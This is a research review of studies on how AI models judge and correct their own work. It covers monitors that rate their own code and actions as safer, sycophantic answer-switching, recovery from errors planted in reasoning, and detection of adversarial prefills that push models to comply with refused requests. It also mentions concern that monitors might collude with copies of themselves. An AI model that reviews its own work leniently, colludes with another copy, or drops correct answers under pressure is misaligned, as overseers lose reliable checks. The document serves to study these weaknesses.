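In a fresh context, models judged their own code hardly any more leniently than other models' code, according to a grid of ratings in *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the researchers' summary of the study on the forum LessWrong. So for code, the bias was strong when a model had written the patch and also found it in its own turn, but either condition alone made little difference.

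One reader of the summary wondered whether part of the effect came from the same text appearing twice in the context. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because another model's patch in the same format would appear just as often and should get the same boost.

It is less obvious how authorship could affect a model's judgement, since any trace of it has to be in the text. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers "in some way", but they didn't test recognition directly, and researchers disagree about how well models can do it. GPT-5 separated its working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly in a fresh context, where the format didn't imply that it was the author. It could therefore overcome most of the misunderstandings that had led it to write bad patches, which weakens the simpler explanation that a model is lenient because it repeats those misunderstandings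 as reviewer.

These results matter to anyone testing a monitor, a model that checks an agent's actions and flags the bad ones. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both formats that implied it was the author. A developer who saw only that result would expect near-perfect monitoring, and might choose a threshold that lets through much more bad code once a model reviews its own work. GPT-5's AUROC on its own patches was lower, at 0.89 and 0.92, but some of the gap may come from differences between the two models. The grids are better evidence because they cover many pairs of models.

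The grids also make it hard to explain the self-correction blind spot as leniency toward one's own work. Tsui, like Chen and colleagues, mostly planted errors that the tested model had not written. The rating bias should be weak for such errors, but both studies found large effects. Perhaps something other than leniency causes those failures, or perhaps authorship affects correction differently from rating.

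### Actions the raters had not chosen

The computer-use scenarios don't fit the pattern in the grids. The researchers supplied all the actions, so none came from the model rating them, yet models still rated an action as less risky when they appeared to have taken it themselves.

An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports risk ratings for 65 high-risk scenarios, such as clicking a phishing link. The average rating fell from 82 out of 100 in a fresh context to 61 in the previous-turn format. In the same-turn format it fell by 15.6 points. These drops are large, given that the models had been made to take the actions.

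One possible reason is that a click looks almost the same whoever makes it, while a patch contains hundreds of small choices that could show a model that it isn't the author. The difference between judging a proposed action and a completed one may also contribute. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

Models aren't reliably lenient toward text that is falsely presented as their own. When Khullar and colleagues presented essays this way, seven of the ten models judged them more harshly on average. Gemma 3 27B shifted furthest toward harshness, by 2.42 points on a ten-point scale, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted furthest toward leniency, by 0.74. The paper also reports that lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones. Both results could hold if the harsh shifts were larger.

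Multiple-choice questions allow a tighter test. A model rated every option, picked one, and then rated them all again. An option's rating might rise just because the option appeared in the model's turn, so the researchers also inserted options the model hadn't picked and compared the increases. Ratings rose more for the options the models had picked. In the 2025 version, the correctness rating of the chosen option rose in 65.0% of cases and fell in 29.9%. Models also became highly confident in their chosen options on a set of 1,000 questions with no valid answer.

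### Telling a model who the author is

Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating in an experiment by Khullar and colleagues. They put insecure patches in a user's message and told the rater that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. For a given model, the average ratings usually stayed within about half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Moving a patch the model had generated into its own turn had a much larger effect. On this evidence, the bias comes mainly from the authorship implied by the turn the work appears in, so developers could do little to control it by stating who wrote the work.

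Anthropic reported something similar in some of its newer models in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude models graded transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable behaviour such as misleading the user. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another leading model, although the same small model had produced them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the transcripts attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism, especially after a reminder that it was Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. The test measured favouritism towards a family of models rather than towards the grader's own actions, but it shows that the effect of a stated author varies between models.

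Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that telling a model whose work it is judging can affect its judgment, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They asked ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Each ingredient was a ready-made sentence, so the selections didn't reflect a model's writing style. The models then rated selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. In one experiment, the researchers labeled each selection in the prompt as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false.

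Labelling a selection as the rater's own raised its score by an average of 0.43 points compared with labelling it as another model's. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label. Who actually made the selection had no measurable effect, which is nearly the reverse of what Khullar and colleagues found.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A difference of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Chae and colleagues therefore found a consistent effect, but it is roughly the size that Khullar and colleagues treat as small compared with the effect of implied authorship. The task Chae and colleagues used also has no right answer, so a label can sway the rating more easily. When they repeated the experiment with research proposals, calling a proposal the rater's own raised its overall score by only 0.2 points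 on a scale from 1 to 10 and slightly lowered its feasibility score.

The stated author can have a larger effect on other kinds of decision than it had on the ratings of insecure patches. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), a model's tendency to stick to an initial answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

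### Thinking longer, and starting afresh

Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens of hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could use when rating the risk of code. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases but not consistently. They suggest that the extra text makes the interaction less like the model's own original output, in which case the improvement wouldn't come from more careful thought.

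This result casts doubt on reasoning as a solution, even though Tsui found only small blind spots in reasoning models. But reasoning may help with the two tasks in different ways. A model with a wrong sum in its working can fix it by doing the sum again. A model rating the risk of a patch has no such calculation to repeat, and it could already give a sensible rating in a fresh context without a larger reasoning budget. The test also covered only one task and one model, which is now old.

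Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the work into a new context before asking for a rating. But a follow-up question in the same conversation is cheaper for developers, because the software can reuse its calculations on the earlier text.

A fresh context may not help a model much in finding specific errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. He scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the model reported. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and those in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

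This is weak evidence against the rating bias. The new session also omitted the original request, so it changed more than the context. The records of these reviews contain no raw model output, and Song excluded one run because he couldn't confirm that its findings were unedited. The errors were also planted, so the model was not judging its own mistakes.

### Self-preference is a separate question

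Researchers had already studied whether models prefer their own writing, a tendency called self-preference. In a typical test, a model picks the better of two answers to the same question, one its own and one from another model. It may pick its own more often because its answers are better. Tests of self-attribution bias avoid this problem because both ratings are of the same text.

Much of the evidence for self-preference has turned out to be unreliable. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model often judges badly on questions it got wrong itself. It may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, and would have voted for another model's wrong answer just as often. On 37,448 questions, the paper compared how often models voted for their own wrong answers with how often they voted for another model's. Only 51% of the initial findings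 of self-preference remained statistically significant.

Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their story ingredients. Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of that advantage came from differences in the quality of the selections and from two models that gave nearly everything the same scores. After accounting for this, the researchers found no overall self-preference. Doubts about self-preference are therefore not evidence against self-attribution bias, and evidence for one shouldn't be used to support the other.

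### The comparison with people

People also tend to defend what they have done. Commitment bias leads people to put more into a failing plan because they started it, and choice-supportive bias leads them to remember an option more favourably because they chose it. One explanation is that admitting a bad decision is uncomfortable. The models' ratings look similar, but a model could produce them without any such discomfort. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers let random sampling settle a model's choice and then placed that choice in the conversation. The model's later preference matched the choice about 99% of the time. Its explanations also fitted the choice, although the reasons it gave need not have influenced it. The model could also have learned this pattern from people's writing, which contains many justifications for past decisions.

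Safety researchers worry that a monitor might collude with another copy of itself by deliberately passing its bad actions. Khullar and colleagues point out that the monitors in their study passed bad actions without any sign of planning to, so lenient ratings alone are poor evidence of collusion.

### How far the results go

All of these tests were short and simple. Khullar and colleagues did not study agents that work through many turns, or what happens when software summarises a long conversation to save space. They could examine only a few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action on its own. Although they describe the same-turn format as a single reply, they also say that the model that produced the work had not been asked to rate it too. They think this may have made the bias look smaller than it would be in actual use.

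The evidence on accuracy is narrower than the evidence on ratings. Only the SWE-bench patches had tests that could show which rating was right, and the published AUROC figures cover only GPT-5's code. In the other settings, a gap between two ratings shows that the format affected the model's judgement. The claim that the fresh-context rating is better rests mostly on examples where the danger is obvious.

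If this view is right, a model should show no special leniency toward peer text in a user or tool message. When the same text appears in the model's own turn, the model should be more lenient if a copy of itself wrote the text than if a different model did.

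## The view that the effect is weak and disappears with training to reason

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these results and still doubt that models have a special weakness for their own errors. Most of the errors in the experiments were not written by the model being tested. Under some of the scoring methods, a model fails if it says nothing about the error or corrects the sum without comment. Many of the largest effects came from models that answered without reasoning first. Perhaps models are poor at finding mistakes, whoever made them, and training them to reason is already fixing that.

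There is good evidence that reasoning models recover from small errors planted in their working. The evidence is much weaker on whether authorship matters and whether models recover from their own mistakes.

### Accepting a fix to one's own draft

Guey and Bougault wanted a test that used text the model had really written and didn't need a model to judge whether a correction was right. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as answering entirely in capital letters or including a particular word.

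Four models wrote drafts, some of them under a prompt designed to make them rush, and the checking program identified the drafts that broke an instruction. For each failed draft, Guey and Bougault kept one small edit that, according to the program, fixed a broken instruction without breaking another. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation, where the prompt called the text only "a draft response". Each model decided three times, and neither was told that a program had already confirmed the edit.

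Models that had written the draft rejected 15.3% of these valid fixes, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. Defensiveness would make the first rate higher than the second. Over 85 drafts, the first rate minus the second was −5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7.

| Model that wrote the draft | Drafts | Author rejected | Fresh model rejected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
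| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

The four author models behaved almost alike, while the fresh judges differed a great deal. Because the fresh judge always came from another model family, each gap mixes the effect of authorship with differences in how strict the judges were. Llama's large negative gap may only mean that its drafts went to strict judges. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem in their rating experiments by having the same model judge the work in a fresh context.

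Guey and Bougault conclude that self-preference is "weak or absent" in this task, but they acknowledge that their sample can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. If fresh models reject about 20% of valid fixes, the model that wrote the text could reject 30%, a rate 50% higher, and a study of this size could miss the difference. The study also used mid-range models, because stronger ones break too few of IFEval's instructions.

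Two smaller pilots also found no defensiveness. In the first, the prompt labelled the draft as either the model's own or another model's. Models accepted 44.3% of the fixes to drafts labelled as their own and 43.5% of the fixes to the others. But there were only 11 drafts, and models made about half the rejections because another edit on the list already dealt with the problem. The second pilot compared the models that had actually written the drafts with fresh models, using one fix for each of 27 drafts. Both groups accepted 84.0%.

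In the main experiment, author models gave a flaw in the edit as their reason for 38 of their 39 rejections. One objection was that an edit added the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The stated reason for the other rejection was a preference for the original. This doesn't sound like defensiveness, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision, and the published breakdown doesn't cover the fresh models' reasons.

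The models that wrote these drafts had an easier task than the models in Tsui's experiments, which had to notice an error without help. A model could overlook a mistake in its own draft and still accept a fix once someone proposed it. The result counts against the idea that models resist correction, but it is little evidence of how often they correct themselves. Based on this result, a sceptic would expect a model to accept fixes to its own text about as often as fixes to a peer's.

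### Recovering without being asked

Some ordinary models correct themselves unprompted. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered the opening, for example by moving a decimal point, swapping multiplication for division, or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". Each of the seven continued from its altered text as if it were partway through its own reply. In a second version, all seven continued from altered openings written by a different model.

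The table gives the percentage of problems each model got right. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models.

| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, own opening altered | GSM8K, other model's opening altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, own opening altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
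| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

When the altered opening was their own, the models other than R1 lost an average of 61.6 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. That loss is large, even though the paper's title stresses that models can correct themselves. Still, the two largest ordinary models reached the right answer in about four problems out of ten without being given any hint that something was wrong. In one case, Llama's altered opening gave a worker's overtime rate as 1.5 times her normal pay, but Llama then wrote that the problem "states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate" and worked out the pay correctly. In other cases, the models corrected the error without mentioning it.

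These figures roughly match Tsui's for errors in the model's own turn, so the two studies differ mostly in emphasis. Silver and colleagues didn't put the altered openings in a user's message, so their results don't show how many of the missed errors a model would have caught there.

The ordinary models did about equally well whichever model had written the opening. This supports the sceptical view, though both kinds of opening were presented as the model's own turn. QwQ did far better on GSM8K when it had written the opening itself, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if it were lenient towards its own text. Silver and colleagues read its replies and found that whether it checked itself depended on the style of the text it was continuing. It often didn't start checking when the opening was in another model's style.

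A single arithmetic error reduces accuracy much less in newer and larger models. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to 100 grade-school problems, with and without an arithmetic error. With the error, accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. It fell only from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2, and didn't fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

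In the study's examples, GPT-4o mini accepted the false sum 42 + 14 = 54 and calculated from it. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a "typo" in the partial solution. Mistral Large said it would check the solution for mistakes, then gave the right figures without identifying the wrong one. Gemini's comment suggests that the partial solution was part of the prompt rather than the model's own turn. The study therefore gives more support to the idea that stronger models find errors more easily than to the idea that they have stopped overlooking their own.

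### Giving way when a user objects

Models often give up their answers too easily when a user disagrees, which is not what we would expect if they were attached to those answers. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected multiple-choice questions on which two models had reached different answers. The first model had been right on about half of them. They showed it the second model's reasoning in two ways. In one, the reasoning came as a user's reply to the answer the first model had just given. In the other, both answers were in a single prompt and the model was asked which was more accurate.

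Seven of the eight models switched more often when the argument came as a user's reply than when they compared the two answers side by side. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned 80.3% of its right answers after a reply and 43.4% in the comparison. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, abandoning 26.8% after a reply and 35.7% in the comparison.

Replies that gave no reason, such as "The answer should be C", led the models to abandon an average of 75.7% of their right answers and 92.9% of their wrong ones. A full argument for the other answer had less effect, at 45.2% and 66.4%. A formal message that gave only the other answer had the least, at 16.4% and 31.7%, but it also included an instruction for the model to take its earlier analysis into account, so tone wasn't the only difference.

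Kim and Khashabi measured whether models switched for good reason by subtracting the share of right answers the models abandoned from the share of wrong answers they abandoned. The difference was 24.6 percentage points in the side-by-side comparison and 17.1 points after the objection "The answer should be C". The objection produced nearly twice as much switching, but the switching depended less on whether the model had been wrong.

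Post-training seems to cause much of this deference, which Nam and colleagues also found in their tests. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer and a faked assistant turn. Apart from one Qwen model that behaved oddly, the base models almost never followed the cues. The paper also identifies a direction in the models' activations that pushes them towards the cued answer, and its effect was three to five times larger after post-training. These results count against the simplest version of the consistency view, because under that view a base model trained only to predict text should already go along with a faked assistant answer. However, base models may give less weight to a chat format they have rarely seen.

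A model can be lenient toward its own text when no one objects and still give way easily when a user does. Suppose it has written 5 × 16 = 96. Without an objection, nothing in the context marks the 96 as doubtful, so the model will probably go on to use it. If the user replies that the answer should be 80, the context now contains a rival answer labeled as the user's, and post-training has taught the model to take that label seriously. It will probably switch. It might also switch if it had written 80 and the user had insisted on 96. In all three cases, it could respond without checking the multiplication.

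The blind spot concerns what models do before anyone objects, so the fact that they yield to users who object is not evidence against it. Yielding is better evidence against any explanation that resembles pride, since a proud model should resist most when challenged.

It also complicates Guey and Bougault's result. The models that wrote the drafts received each edit as a follow-up in an ongoing conversation, while the fresh models judged the draft and the edit together. Kim and Khashabi studied a similar difference and found that the follow-up usually made models more willing to change. Deference to the user could have offset a small reluctance to accept corrections, leaving it undetected.

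Reasoning models are mostly better than ordinary models at keeping right answers. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models factual multiple-choice questions and followed each right answer with eight objections in random order. The objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that most people disagreed. GPT-4o, the ordinary model used for comparison, stayed right 91.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.1 stayed right 98.9% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 (89.9%) and Claude 4.5 (86.3%) did worse than GPT-4o.

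On a second score, which penalises early reversals more heavily, every reasoning model except Claude did better than GPT-4o. Claude changed its answer at least once on 347 of the 664 questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 30 questions for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Naming a specific wrong answer was among the most effective objections for every model. GPT-4o is older than the models it was compared with and answered fewer questions correctly at first, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from training to reason.

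### Bad thoughts in a reasoning model's working

A reasoning model does most of its checking in its thinking, so an error placed there is a harder test than one in a finished reply. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two abilities in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. First they showed a model a question and a passage of thinking, and asked whether the passage was useful. Then they put the same passage at the start of the model's own thinking and let the model continue thinking from there.

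Some passages were empty rambling. Others worked on an unrelated question, on a slightly altered version of the right question, or on the right question with mistakes. When asked, larger models recognised the unrelated thinking almost perfectly, but they answered far fewer questions correctly when their own working began with it. In the worst case across all the passages, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

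Larger models did no better with short unrelated openings. When Yang and colleagues used only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. They read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that in 28 it had continued in the style of the unrelated passage. In 29 of the 30 it stopped at least once to reconsider, but it rechecked details of the unrelated problem without detecting that it was the wrong one.

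This looks like another form of Tsui's result, but the comparison is looser, since the models were asked directly about the passage in one test and given no hint in the other. The passages with mistakes are also weak evidence of leniency, because the models often failed to recognise those mistakes even when asked.

Telling the models to look for errors in their thinking changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after flawed working and after complete solutions to the altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy on those problems.

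von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came to a much more favourable conclusion. They started with correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models, on 600 competition maths problems that all the models could solve. They cut each chain at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and made a change there, such as adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The model that had written the chain continued it eight times, and they counted a recovery if at least five of the continuations reached the right answer.

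Most models recovered almost every time, and the pattern held for science and logic problems. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least. The two strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps in a row, when they could reason between those steps.

von Recum and colleagues object that the earlier experiment was more like an attack on the prompt, because the planted thinking had nothing to do with what the model itself had been thinking. That is a fair criticism, though their own test is an easy one in other respects. They left the earlier part of a correct chain in place, so the model usually had something sound to return to, and they used only problems that it had already solved. Yang and colleagues gave their models nothing but the bad passage.

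The two studies agree better where their methods are closest. von Recum and colleagues also tried inserting the opening of an unrelated train of thought, which was particularly disruptive for EXAONE-Deep-32B. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early insertion of this kind raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points. Adding it after an early wrong step raised the rate by less than one point, presumably because the models were already recovering. So reasoning models seem good at rejecting a false step within a problem, but much worse at noticing that they are working on the wrong problem.

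Their recovery also depends on how the thinking is worded. In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before, and the share rose sharply after most of the changes. von Recum and colleagues also had an ordinary model rewrite the chains in smoother prose while keeping the content the same. After the rewritten text, only 7.6% of sentences expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. QwQ's trouble with another model's openings fits this pattern. A reasoning model may have learned to check itself mainly when the text already reads like its own hesitant thinking.

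Recovery also takes more thinking. A wrong step made the thinking 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models, and almost five times as long in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

Some of the improvement doesn't depend on whose text the model is checking. von Recum and colleagues also tested reasoning models on Tyen and colleagues' task of finding the first mistake in PaLM 2's solutions. OpenAI's o3 found it in 92.0% of the shuffled-object problems and 82.7% of the logical deduction problems, compared with 62.3% and 40.7% for GPT-4. This supports the sceptic's claim that much of the original difficulty was in finding errors at all. However, one of the distilled R1 models scored only 25.0% on logical deduction.

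### The mistakes that are left

All of these recoveries were from planted errors. If a model catches its easy mistakes as it writes, the ones that remain in its answers are those it couldn't catch, so it can do very well on planted errors and still correct few of its own.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind in three older models without reasoning training. Each model attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then was given its wrong solutions back and asked to check and correct them. DeepSeek's chat model made only 30 mistakes and corrected 5 of them (16.7%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of its 168 (26.8%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of its 148 (29.1%). Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek more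 often misread the problem or reasoned badly about it.

The data barely support this explanation, though it is sensible. With only 30 mistakes, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, and Claude had labelled only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong. DeepSeek corrected 8 mistakes when told which step it had marked as faulty and 5 without this hint, although Li says the hint made correction worse in all three models.

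Even if the paradox is real, it doesn't make the stronger model worse to use. DeepSeek still had 25 wrong answers after checking, compared with 123 for GPT-3.5 and 105 for Claude.

Repeated checking widened the difference. With up to three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its mistakes, Claude 60.8% and DeepSeek only 20.0%. The test included only wrong solutions, so these figures don't show whether the procedure would also have spoiled right answers, as it did in Huang and colleagues' tests.

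For reasoning models, the closest evidence is Phan and colleagues' finding that final answers were rarely right when the thinking had gone wrong on its own. This is what we would expect if training to reason mainly removes the errors a model can detect. Such training may well shrink the blind spot but leave mistakes that the model would miss in anyone's work.

The gains from reasoning depend on what a study measures:

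| Measure | Better in reasoning models? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error planted in the model's own turn | Yes | Tsui found small blind spots |
| Staying accurate after a run of wrong totals | Yes | Sinha and colleagues found no decline with thinking on |
| Recovering from an altered opening | Mostly | Silver and colleagues found that R1 lost little, but QwQ struggled with another model's openings |
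| Finding mistakes in another model's solutions | Mostly | von Recum and colleagues found large gains, though not for every model |
| Keeping a right answer when a user objects | Mostly | Li and colleagues found eight of nine more consistent than GPT-4o |
| Naming a planted error on request | Varies | Chen and colleagues found that R1 always did so and Qwen3-30B about half the time |
| Abandoning an unrelated line of thought | No sign of it | Yang and colleagues found poor recovery, with no ordinary models for comparison |
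| Rating the risk of its own code | Not consistently | Khullar and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped only in some cases |

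## Whether a model treats planted text as its own

Most of the recovery rates for reasoning models, and most of the failures of ordinary ones, come from tests in which someone else put the error in the model's turn. Tsui considers planted errors essential for studying self-correction. Khullar and colleagues found that tests with text from another writer can miss much of a model's leniency. Both can be right, because they are trying to measure different things.

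### Two uses for a planted error

A model's own mistakes tend to come from questions that are hard for it, so collecting more of them wouldn't show whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to use it. An experimenter who plants an error can choose a question the model is able to answer.

A drawback of this method is that the size of the effect depends on the experiment. Tsui says his average blind spot of 64.5% does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use. His figure of 4.3% to 10.8% for models' own mistakes is only a lower bound on the share they could have caught.

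Khullar and colleagues wanted to know how well a model monitors its own work, so they needed work the model had produced. Their results for GPT-5's patches showed the risk of using another model's work instead.

Planted text can be another writer's work or the model's own output, saved and inserted later. Khullar and colleagues used saved output for their previous-turn ratings of code, and the leniency persisted even when the model had reasoned before writing and the replayed conversation left that reasoning out. Insertion alone therefore doesn't remove the bias, and it seems to matter more whether the text is what the model would have written. In the computer-use test, the researchers supplied the actions. They suspect that some models could tell the actions weren't their own, which would make the bias in that test look smaller than it is.

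### An odd word and an implanted intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) studied how a model might notice that an answer wasn't its own. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as their answer. In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

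A model could reach this judgment by working out again what it would have said, or by referring back to its activations from before the answer, which already contain a prediction of the next word. To test the second possibility, Lindsey changed those activations and left the text alone. He recorded a model's activations while asking it to talk about a particular word, then subtracted the average of its activations for 100 other words. He added the resulting vector to the activations while the model read the sentence.

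With the vector for "bread" added, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for having thought of it. The reason made little sense, and the model then backed away from it. In another example, it gave a more plausible reason and stuck to it.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. To check that any effect came from the match, he compared the matching vector with no vector and with the vector for an unrelated word. Adding the matching vector later, while the model read the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and versions of them trained to avoid refusals. The matching vector reduced disavowals most in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the others showed a smaller reduction.

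This ability is unreliable and probably narrow. In a separate test, Lindsey asked models whether they noticed a concept he had added to their activations. The two Opus models noticed and named it only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. That test also worked best at a different layer, which suggests a different mechanism.

The experiment doesn't show that a model remembers writing its answers. Without Lindsey's intervention, the activations before an answer depend only on the text before it, so they are the same whether the model or an experimenter supplies the answer. These activations contain a prediction, which a model can use to detect an answer it would have been unlikely to give. A planted mistake should pass this check if the model would probably have made the same mistake itself. If the model had picked an unlikely word by chance, it would have the same grounds for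 disowning that word as for disowning "bread".

Most planted errors are less conspicuous than "bread". A line such as 5 × 16 = 96 is relevant and has the right form, with only one wrong number, so we can't tell from these results whether a model would treat it as its own.

### What models notice when someone asks

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) started the replies of ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with text meant to make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. They then asked the models Lindsey's question. Where the added text had worked, the models said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the replies. The question is a little ambiguous, since the model had written the rest of the reply itself.

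The answers also depended on the question's wording. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the Qwen3 models nearly always answered no, whether or not the response began with planted text. Training models to answer the first question correctly didn't improve their answers to the second.

When models denied writing a reply, they mostly cited safety or their refusal rules. Nguyen and colleagues then edited the weights of six models to suppress refusals, and the models became almost as likely to claim the planted replies as ordinary ones. The denials had apparently been a reaction to harmful content, which a wrong sum does not contain.

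Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by using harmless preferences. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each of eight models, they kept the questions on which it chose the same option in all seven rewordings. They then planted text that argued for one option, placing it in the model's thinking, at the start of its answer, or in a previous turn. For commercial models that don't allow planted thinking, they put imitation thinking in the visible reply.

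They measured detection and resistance. Detection means that the model gives a one-word verdict afterwards that some of its earlier text wasn't its own. Resistance means that its final choice goes against the planted text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the planted passages that argued against its preference, depending on where they were placed, and never disowned its own text. Four of the other models almost never detected any. Under Wang and colleagues' strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the passages planted in its thinking. Warning models in advance also raised detection, but it made them disown more of their own text.

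In some conditions, resisting planted text was more common than detecting it. When passages were planted in its thinking, Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted choice 48.6% of the time, but in about half of those cases it later said that all the text was its own. When the planted text was the start of its answer, the more common mismatch was detecting the text but still going along with it, which happened in 28% of cases.

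To see what models were responding to, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword passages that each model had written on instruction, keeping the arguments the same. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 20% to about 54%. Gemini 3 Flash was no better at detecting the reworded passages.

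Rewording a passage had no consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the passage argued against the model's usual choice. This dependence is partly true by definition, because resisting a passage that supports the model's usual choice means abandoning that choice. The result still suggests that a model's style and its preferences give it separate cues about whether text is its own.

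In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant turn in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever said unprompted that something was wrong, and they did so rarely. When asked directly, several models could distinguish original turns from replacements. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. All the models saw the same conversations, so the original turns weren't their own either. The test therefore measures whether a model notices a turn that doesn't belong, which is easier to explain than recognising its own work.

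When models judged whether records of coding agents were their own, they often relied on incidental clues. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 classified almost every attempt as not its own, including most of its own successful ones.

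If models are less likely to identify failed work as their own, an error may itself make a passage seem like someone else's. Yet GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-5.2, inflated its ratings most for its own failing patches. A model's answers about authorship may therefore be a poor guide to how leniently it judges the work.

### Recognising its own writing

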